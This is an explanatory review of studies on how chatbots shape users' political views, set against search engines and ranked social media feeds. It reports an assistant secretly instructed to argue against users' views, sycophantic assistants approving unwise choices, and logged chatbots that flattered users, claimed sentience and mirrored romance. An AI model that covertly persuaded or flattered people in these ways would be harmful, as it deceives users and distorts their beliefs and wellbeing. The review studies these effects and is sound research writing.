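Researchers can require people to use the assistant or let them decide how much to use it. Requiring it means everyone uses it a similar amount, though perhaps an amount nobody would have chosen. Free use is more realistic, but people who often discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who never do, so comparing heavy and light users confuses the chatbot's effect with differences between the users themselves. To avoid this, researchers use what statisticians call an *intention-to-treat* comparison, in which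 they compare everyone they assigned to one assistant with everyone they assigned to another, including people who barely used theirs.

Switching off the assistant's memory makes results easier to interpret, because every conversation starts without information from earlier ones. But stored memories can make replies more agreeable and less varied, so a study without memory may underestimate the effect of commercial assistants.

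Asking about beliefs every week shows when they change, but it also reminds people of the subject, and they may repeat last week's answer to seem consistent. Asking several times before the experiment starts has a clearer benefit, because researchers can adjust for each person's usual answer. Velez and colleagues adjusted mainly for earlier answers, and their margin of error was 0.035 standard deviations. With groups of the same size, comparing only the final answers would have given a margin of about 0.08.

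Dropout can distort a result if the assistant causes people to quit. Suppose 100 tenants use an assistant that challenges them. Twenty resent it, end up 90% certain of their view and quit before the final survey, while the other eighty end up 65% certain. The true average is 70%, but the survey average is 65%, so the survey overstates how open-minded the assistant made people. Researchers therefore check whether similar numbers and kinds of people leave each group. In the twelve-week trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and those who answered were similar across groups.

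The remaining choice is the dose, or how often the topic comes up. In a study where participants use the AI freely, researchers can influence the dose but can't set it, and in the twelve-week trial this mattered more than anything else.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, like commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

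The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without that instruction.
- 632 people also had the unmodified assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income.

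The first two groups talked to the survey's chatbot about autumn instead. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is easy to mention in everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. The assistant's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences of argument about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally.

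| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the assistant's side, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069. It counted as statistically significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which detects only movement toward the assistant's side. The estimate of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

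The effect did not grow over time either. Participants answered one question about basic income in seven weekly surveys. The seven estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was significant.

The flat line is less surprising given that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in that group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economic news story on the home screen and suggested questions about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Much of the exposure came in the last three weeks, so there was little effect for the earlier surveys to detect.

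### Correcting for exposure

An average over the whole group includes people who never heard the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, researchers divide by the difference that assignment made to exposure:

effect on people who heard the argument = effect of assignment ÷ increase in the share who heard it

The hidden instruction added 51 percentage points to the share of final-survey respondents who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations. In the whole covert group, including people who skipped the final survey, 44% had such a conversation. That is fewer than the 60% who saw a mention, partly because some mentions were too hedged to count as argument.

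The correction assumes that the instruction changed views only through conversations that counted as argument. If hedged mentions also changed some minds, the corrected figure includes their effect, and the true effect of the argued conversations is below 0.07. The correction also assumes that the instruction made nobody less likely to hear the argument, which is easy to accept because under 1% of people with the unmodified assistant heard it at all. The corrected figure is an average for people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to argue, and others might react differently.

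Even after the correction, the covert effect is only about a fifth of the overt one, so rare exposure can't fully explain the gap. The covert arguments were also much shorter. More frequent exposure did not seem to increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings for a covert argument each person would provide. The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 conversations containing such an argument, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted by about the same amount.

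Timing probably also matters. The overt conversation took place inside the survey, so people answered immediately afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099, or 0.14 after the correction. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.059 before the correction. These comparisons are only suggestive because people choose what to talk about and when.

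A pilot on the same service gives better evidence that such effects fade. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer significant. Nobody knows how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled the four-week follow-up survey. The tenfold gap between the two methods might be much smaller after a month.

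Participants noticed the covert campaign a little. Their ratings of how much the service tried to persuade them were 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. They had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

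### Why the trial does not settle the question of agreement

The hidden instruction was to argue against each person's view, so the small effect is evidence about covert persuasion and doesn't show that eight weeks of sycophancy are equally harmless.

An assistant that agrees too readily can do so whenever a user voices an opinion, whereas one that promotes basic income has to wait for a conversation about money and then change the subject slightly. If the tenant complains about her landlord three times a week, the assistant can agree with her three times a week.

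Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert group, generated new replies to them under the overt instruction, and had a reward model score both the covert and overt replies. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. Training on users' ratings would thus tend to discourage open campaigning, though it often encourages agreement.

The trial also can't show how an ordinary assistant affects people's views, because all three groups used one for twelve weeks. If it slowly made everyone more moderate or more certain, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

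### How often people talk about politics

Estimates of how often people discuss politics with chatbots depend heavily on what counts as political. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis of data that Anthropic released, put politics and public records at about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. It was the 66th most common of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations ended in an explanation, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. The topic's share of conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May.

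Velez and colleagues cite a later analysis by Anthropic, covering the last week of September 2026. Elections and voting made up 0.51% of US conversations, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. Conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections once every 20 weeks on average, and politics in the broader sense once every 12 days.

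The broader definition would include rent control, but it also covers many other subjects. On Velez and colleagues' service, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, compared with 4.5% about everyday questions of money and work. If the effects of a conversation fade within weeks, most people will not discuss any one political issue often enough for those effects to add up.

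However, averages don't show that some people discuss politics every day. Velez and colleagues expect these people to be the most politically engaged, with the views that are hardest to change. That seems right for views on abortion. It seems less likely for a voter who asks about an obscure ballot measure the night before an election, since she may have no view yet and hear about it from nobody else. People also use Claude a lot for business and school work, so politics may make up a different share of conversations with other assistants.

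### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* directly tested the effects of an AI's agreement in a three-week trial. Participants, who resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. The researchers chose situations where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval could do harm in such cases.

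The neutral version differed from an ordinary chatbot because a second model call removed any validating language from its replies. The comparison therefore shows the effect of active approval rather than of a slightly more agreeable product.

Three weeks with the sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on *intellectual humility*, or recognizing that one's own views may be wrong (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations from the neutral group). People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their perspective than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Certainty also did not rise from session to session.

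With roughly 340 people per group, the margin of error for humility is about 0.15 standard deviations at most. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but an effect the size of the covert campaign's would be too small to detect. Participants could also bring a different dilemma each time. The AI might tell someone on Monday that she was right about her sister and on Wednesday that she was right to skip the gym, without affirming the same belief twice. Repeated agreement with the same belief might have a different effect.

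In another experiment by the same researchers, with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than the neutral version did, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found larger effects on people's belief that they were right, but they compared sycophantic replies with critical ones. The two experiments measured different things, but the new result adds to the suspicion that criticism caused much of the difference between those two groups.

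#### Whom people turn to

The sycophantic assistant changed where people wanted to get advice. Participants rated how inclined they were to ask their assistant and to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though it spent as much time with other people.

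Several shorter experiments help to explain this:

- When 228 people rated what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They valued information about equally from both.
- Another 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support, recognition and certainty, but not for information.
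- Among 592 people who had one conversation with either version, those with the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand.

This matters for beliefs because friends are an independent source of evidence. The tenant may have a friend who lets out a flat, and that friend may be the only person who tells her what repairs cost. If she decides after a pleasant chat with an assistant that she has discussed the matter enough, she will miss her friend's view, even if the assistant never changed her mind about anything. The trial doesn't show that this happened, since the researchers did not count how many opinions people heard from others.

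In the choice experiment, participants had only three turns with each version of the assistant, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Neither the order of the versions nor the subject discussed affected their choice. People who chose the sycophantic version were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This does not necessarily conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not want more flattery than usual, because the neutral assistant here offered less validation than an ordinary chatbot. A choice after three turns is also based only on a first impression, and may not predict what someone keeps using for months.

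#### Asking for a verdict

An assistant's style may also change the questions people ask. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied requests that treat a chatbot as an authority on a personal matter, where the user asks for a verdict ("Is this relationship right for me?") rather than for things to consider in reaching their own. They analysed 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories, and found that requests for verdicts made up a growing share of these people's subjective personal questions. The participants underestimated how often they made such requests, and many were unhappy when they found out.

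The researchers then applied the same method to 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a longitudinal study of sycophantic AI. People whose assistant was sycophantic asked for verdicts more often. Asking for verdicts can narrow people's views in a way that opinion surveys would miss. For example, "Should I sign this lease?" invites one answer, rather than the several a user might get by asking what could go wrong with it. Fifty-two volunteers are too few to show how common the trend is, and someone who asks for a verdict may still ignore it.

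### Repeated use and personalisation

Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the effect of using an assistant repeatedly from the effect of giving it information about the user. For five days in a row, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group's assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, personality and habits.

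Repeated use seemed to matter more than personalisation. In all three groups, participants felt closer to the assistant each day and found it more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalisation sped this up or made participants more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the assistant in a final test.

After the first conversation, people with a personalised assistant were less inclined to take its advice. This was true even in the memory group, whose assistant had nothing to remember yet. Both groups' assistants had received instructions on how to personalise, so these must somehow have put people off. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group.

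Memory did appear to affect how much people revealed. The number of personal details they shared grew in all three groups, but faster with the assistant that remembered. Over months, this could make mirroring more likely, because each detail makes the user's outlook easier to infer. Participants did not report sharing more, so a study that relied on self-reports would have missed the increase.

The evidence on repeated use is weaker than the evidence on personalisation, because participants were randomly assigned to a personalised or non-personalised assistant but all went through the same five days. No group answered the same questions every day without talking to an assistant, so some of the rise in closeness could come from growing familiar with the study. The analysis also includes only people who finished all five sessions, and those who disliked the assistant may have been more likely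 to quit.

Five days of memory is also much less than a commercial assistant stores over a year. The researchers asked about closeness, advice and disclosure, not about how many sides of a question people could see. Their results make it less likely that memory quickly increases people's trust in an assistant, but don't show whether it narrows what they believe.

### What logs of delusional spirals can show

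The most worrying cases involve far more use than any of these trials. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their relatives' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. One died by suicide. Many came to the study through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, whereas someone who used every available turn in the three-week trial would have exchanged about 480 messages.

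The researchers defined 28 codes for message content, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious, and used a Gemini model to apply them. The model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by describing a suggestion as worth billions.

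In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too, and to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This pattern looks like the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' model.

However, Moore and colleagues chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and left out logs without signs of delusion, so the logs can't show how common such spirals are. They also can't show that sycophancy caused the spirals, because there is no comparison with people who received equally sycophantic replies and came to no harm. The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes messages that merely summarise what the user said, which chatbots do with everyone. People who are already absorbed may both write more romantic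 messages and stay longer, so the messages themselves may not prolong conversations.

The labels are uncertain too. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, and agreement was much lower for some codes. Most of the messages whose model is known involved GPT-4o, now an older model.

Self-selected cases can still show that a harm is possible and what it looks like. A trial with a thousand ordinary users could easily miss a harm that affects one person in ten thousand, and researchers could not ethically try to produce it in an experiment. They can use the logs from self-selected cases to identify patterns to look for in the records of people who were not chosen for a bad outcome. If chatbots' claims to be sentient also come before delusions in those records, the case for a causal role becomes stronger.

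### The missing study

None of these studies followed people for several months as they used an ordinary assistant, with its memory on, for whatever they liked, and repeatedly measured the range of views they knew and took seriously. Velez and colleagues came closest to ordinary use, but they studied covert argument and only one policy. The three-week trial studied agreement, but the assistant had no memory and the topics came from a list. Akbulut and colleagues studied memory, but only for five days.

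A research proposal titled *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* describes much of the missing design. It would divide 600 to 900 adults into three groups for six months. One group would get free access to a chatbot under ordinary settings, and another would get the same chatbot instructed to present several perspectives and flag uncertainty. The third would get no chatbot from the researchers. At the start and after six months, participants would report their positions on eight to ten policy areas, their confidence in those positions and their feelings about the other party. They would also take a shorter survey halfway through. Nothing in the proposal indicates that the study has begun.

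The proposed study would have trouble detecting small effects. With 200 to 300 people per group, the margin of error would be 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations. If adjusting for earlier answers helped as much as it did for Velez and colleagues, the margin would still be 0.07 to 0.09, more than twice the effect they found. People in the third group could also use any other chatbot, as the proposal acknowledges, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

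The planned measures would detect changes in opinion and in exposure to opposing views, but not in within-person range. To measure that range, the researchers could ask participants every month to list the arguments they know on each side of a few issues. A tenant whose rating of rent control stays at 6 for half a year might list five opposing arguments in January and two in June.

Randomising whether a chatbot's memory is on could be more practical than keeping people away from chatbots. Researchers could pay people to leave memory on or switch it off in their existing accounts, and otherwise use them as usual. The comparison would show what memory adds to an ordinary assistant's effect, but not the whole effect of using one, because both groups would still talk to a chatbot.

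Companies already hold months of conversations, but outsiders can't yet use them to follow individual people over time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups chose questions to ask about samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers saw only totals and descriptions of clusters. According to the accompanying *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), every study draws its own random sample from its own period, which helps protect privacy but prevents researchers from following the same person from one month to the next. The conversations also contain no survey answers. To connect what an assistant wrote with what its users came to believe, a company would have to recruit people willing to answer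 questions for months and let researchers link the answers to their chats.

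## Comparing direct answers with ranked feeds and search results

If the tenant hadn't asked a chatbot about rent control, she might have used a search engine or come across an argument about it on social media. If those sources would have narrowed her view more than the chatbot does, switching to the chatbot leaves her with a broader view, even if the chatbot flatters her a little.

A chatbot gives a user a *direct answer*, a single composed reply to her question. A search engine gives her a list of pages to choose from. Most social media platforms give her a *ranked feed*, a stream of posts that an algorithm orders by predicting what she will engage with.

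### Six differences and where they should lead

| | Chatbot | Search engine | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The user | The user | The platform |
| What she gets | One composed reply | A list of pages | A stream of posts |
| Sources | Merged, sometimes with links | Visible | Visible |
| What developers optimise for | Approval of the reply | A match with the query | Engagement, such as clicks and viewing time |
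| Questioning the answer | She can ask a follow-up | She can only search again | She can reply to the author |
| Other people | None | Authors of the pages | Authors and commenters |

People can only ask about what occurs to them. The tenant won't ask about direct housing allowances if she has never heard of them, so chatbots and search engines should both leave her with a narrower range of ideas than a source that shows her things she didn't ask for. A feed shows her such things, but selects them partly based on her past clicks. How much this narrows her reading depends on the algorithm. The shopping simulation by Yang and colleagues retrained each recommender on users' choices after every round. The traditional recommenders generally narrowed what users saw more than newer ones built on generative models did.

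A balanced direct answer should widen what a one-sided reader sees. Given ten links, she can open only the three that agree with her, whereas the answer includes the opposing case. For a reader who would have read all ten pages, a single answer probably narrows what she sees, because it leaves out most of what the pages contain and she can't tell what is missing.

Merging sources into one answer should make disagreement less visible. On a results page, a tenants' union and a landlords' association appear under their own names, so a user knows that there are two sides and what each one wants. An AI's answer may present both groups' claims as what "research suggests". On the other hand, the user may consider an argument that they would have dismissed if they had known it came from the landlords.

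Training a chatbot for approval pushes it toward the user's view, which should reinforce that view. The effect of ranking for engagement is harder to predict. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that sensational, moralising and hostile posts tend to get more engagement. A feed may therefore show a tenant many posts by landlords, but mainly ones that insult tenants. She would see more diverse content, but might still end up further from the landlords than before.

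Unlike a ranked feed or search results, a chatbot lets a user ask "What would a landlord say to that?" and reliably get an answer within seconds. Asking such questions should widen the range of arguments the user knows, but the user can just as easily ask the chatbot to explain away an objection.

Finally, when she talks to a chatbot, she has no contact with people in the other camp, so she misses both the benefits and the risks of that contact. A landlord in her feed is proof that somebody really holds the view, and contact with him could bring the two camps together if he is likeable or drive them apart if he is awful.

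These effects pull in different directions, and reasoning alone can't settle which is biggest.

### Blank boxes and one-sided questions

An early test, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), gave each of 115 Americans one of three disputed questions, such as whether the government should provide universal healthcare. Participants researched it with at least three queries and then wrote a short essay. One group used a web search tool, another used a chatbot running GPT-4, and a third used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three tools drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

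The researchers scored each person's queries as the share that sought support for their existing view minus the share that sought the opposite. A tenant who favors rent control and made three queries about its benefits and two about its costs would score 60% − 40% = 20%. The average score was 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. People made about 3.5 queries each with the chatbots, so on average they made about half a query more in support of their view than against it.

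Wording probably explains much of this. People tend to write full sentences to a chatbot, and a question like "How does rent control help tenants?" is more one-sided than the search term "rent control". Sharma and colleagues had considered this possibility beforehand, because earlier research found that people phrase spoken queries more expressively. Their search tool also matched words rather than meanings, which may have encouraged short queries. Someone typing whole questions into a modern search engine might behave more like the chatbot users. In a second experiment, with 213 people, queries became more one-sided when the chatbot's opinions matched the user's.

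Narrowing can also happen when users have no opinion to defend. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to pick a live event they would like to attend from a catalogue of about 4,000. One group used a search box and menus for the date and type of event, another used a chatbot, and a third had both interfaces. The events fell into three segments: music, sports, and arts and theatre.

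| | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments explored, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

In the last row, only the difference between the chatbot and the combined version was statistically significant. But among people who started with nothing particular in mind, chatbot users valued their choice about $16 less than menu users did. People looking for a specific artist or team did about equally well with all three versions.

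The most likely cause of these results is that chatbot users start with a blank box and have to guess what the catalogue contains, which menu users can see. One participant asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't have. Flattery can't explain the results, because the chatbot had no profile of the user and returned the closest matches to each request. The quality of the model didn't matter either, since an older GPT model and two newer ones produced similar outcomes. However, the count of segments somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a menu user can look into a new segment with one click, while a chatbot user has to write another message.

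The equivalent for rent control would be a tenant who asks only about the policies she already knows. An assistant could compensate by starting the conversation itself. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested this with 28 people aged 19 to 34, who browsed posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media platform where both researchers work. About 80% of the posts in each starting feed came from just two or three of 14 categories, such as food and fashion. Over 15 minutes, people looked at an average of:

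- 2.8 categories with the feed alone
- 4.6 with a search bar added
- 4.1 with a chatbot that waited for a request
- 7.4 with a chatbot that described the feed's slant and offered suggestions to click on

Half of the people with the waiting chatbot hadn't opened it after five minutes, and some later said they hadn't known what to write.

The study is too small to give a good estimate, with only 14 people per chatbot. Part of the increase follows from the design, because once someone clicked a suggestion, the system replaced 20–30% of the posts at each refresh. Everyone tried the feed and the search bar before the chatbot, so practice or boredom could affect comparisons between those tools and the chatbots, though not the comparison between the two chatbots. Still, the large gap between the two chatbots suggests that who starts the interaction may matter more than whether the tool is a chatbot.

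Both studies measured how varied the topics were. Someone can move from food to travel without learning what other people think, so the results apply to opinions only if people explore arguments in much the same way as they explore concerts.

### What people believe afterwards

Asking one-sided questions does not always make people's opinions more one-sided. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, average positions moved by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale, whichever tool people used. In every group, participants' essays leaned toward their original view by about 35 percentage points. The chatbot drew on balanced documents, which may have offset the one-sided questions.

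The groups did differ on one measure. At the end, participants read an article that supported their view and another that opposed it. On a five-point scale, searchers agreed with the supporting article 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, while the gap was 1.8 and 1.9 points in the two chatbot groups. This could mean that the chatbots made people less open to the other side. But the researchers hadn't measured reactions to such articles beforehand, and although they adjusted for people's earlier positions, groups of about 40 can easily differ by chance. The result should be repeated with more people before anyone relies on it.

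The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger comparison. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

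The researchers then ran trials with 2,858 people, of whom 1,147 took part in the comparison with search. Each person rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. For their research, some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest searched the internet themselves. The two topics each person didn't research served as controls.

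Doing research with either a chatbot or search made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, to almost the same extent. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes rather than 20.

That interval runs from chatbots being about a third worse than search to 50% better, which is wider than the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large gap between the two methods, but it doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

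Researching topics with a chatbot or through search had no clear effect on people's trust in institutions, experts, media and technology, and the two groups didn't differ. It made people's political opinions on those topics somewhat more progressive, by about the same amount with both methods.

Luettgau and colleagues also found no difference in extremism, but they counted a change only when someone crossed from one side of the scale to the other. A tenant who moved from mild support for rent control to mild opposition would count, while one who moved from mild to total support would not. This measure can't detect the belief reinforcement that critics of chatbots worry about.

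In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe, compared with the ordinary version. Agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme in other experiments, but in those, people were discussing their opinions. People checking whether a statement is true may pay less attention to which side the chatbot takes.

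The two comparisons with search don't contradict each other. Sharma and colleagues found that people ask slanted questions. The UK trial didn't report on the questions people asked, but it found that they learned about as much from conversational AI as from search. Neither study measured how many arguments people knew on each side at the end.

### What happens when researchers change a feed

The best evidence on how social media affects opinions comes from field experiments that changed the ranking of people's own feeds. These experiments compare one feed with another, so they show how much ranking matters but not whether a chatbot would do better.

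The biggest early studies took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change.

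Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* when they reduced how often people saw posts from politically like-minded sources. Other studies in the same project removed reshared posts or political advertisements and also found no effect on polarisation. However, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the period, so the comparison group in the newest-first study didn't have an ordinary feed throughout.

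Later researchers worked without the platforms' cooperation, and several did find effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users to switch between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X feeds. Stray and colleagues used the same technique to test five new algorithms on three platforms.

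| Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching X's algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Switching X's algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Fewer hostile political posts on X | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| More hostile political posts on X | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
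| More constructive posts or news on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Affective polarisation* means feeling warm toward one's own party and cold toward the other. It differs from disagreement about policy, so the tenant could stop despising landlords without changing her mind about rent control.

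#### Why switching on and switching off differ

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues may explain Meta's null results. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media. People who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. They also began to follow more conservative activists. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so they keep seeing those accounts' posts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

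The asymmetry could also reflect who was switched to the algorithm. These people came from the 24% of participants who had previously used the chronological feed, and they may have been easier to influence for other reasons.

An experiment that switched off a chatbot's memory could have the same problem. If a year with memory on has already changed what a tenant asks about and how she asks, switching it off might change nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude that memory never had an effect.

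X's algorithm moved the average view to the right but had no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility between the camps) or on which party people supported. A study that measured only this hostility would have missed the shift.

#### How much hostile posts matter

Piccardi and colleagues changed the content more precisely, using a language model to pick out posts that combined several features, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. Moving them down the feed cut exposure by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

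The effects on warmth are small, and their confidence intervals nearly include zero. But reversing the treatment also reversed the direction of the effect, which would be an odd coincidence if there were no real effect. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but these changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. Participants used the altered feeds from before the 2024 election until early 2025, though only on desktop computers, and the final survey got just 3,739 responses. Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The two most effective algorithms lowered it by slightly more than 0.04. One ranked compassionate and well-reasoned posts higher and insulting ones lower, and the other added news from a politically varied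 list of outlets.

With ten main outcomes, one could easily reach statistical significance by chance. However, the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction and consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' findings. The news algorithm didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

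These results suggest that ranking has small effects, which depend on what the algorithm promotes. They don't support the idea that feeds inevitably drive people to extremes. Changing everyone's feed might have a larger effect, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post, but experiments that change only scattered individuals' feeds can't measure that.

### The Financial Times analysis

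Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots favourably with social media in a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, arguing that social media over-represents the radical left and right, while chatbots draw people away from the extremes.

For the chatbot half, he had simulated users discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, with several popular chatbots. According to Hvylya, half of the simulated users came with background information and half without. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled toward the centre-left and Grok toward the centre-right. As James Rosen-Birch describes the method in UnHerd (2026), the analysis then combined the user's starting opinion with the chatbot's response:

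new view = 0.8 × starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's view

If the tenant starts at 90 and the chatbot gives her replies that score 65, her new view is 72 + 13 = 85. If her landlord starts at 10 and gets replies that score 30, he ends at 14. The gap between them falls from 80 points to 71. The formula makes the gap shrink whenever the replies to two users are closer together than the users are. The analysis measured only the positions of the replies and assumed everything else, including the formula for how users' views change.

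Rosen-Birch's best objection is to that assumption. The 20% weight was supposed to come from research on AI persuasion published in *Science*, but the chatbots in that research were instructed to persuade people, and the results don't support a general 20% shift toward whatever view a model expresses. A smaller weight would produce a smaller shift in the same direction. The direction would be wrong only if people treat a reply as support for their own side rather than as a position to move toward.

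Experiments with people offer mixed support for the formula. Ordinary chatbots narrowed the gap between people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but they did not narrow the gap between the parties in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment.

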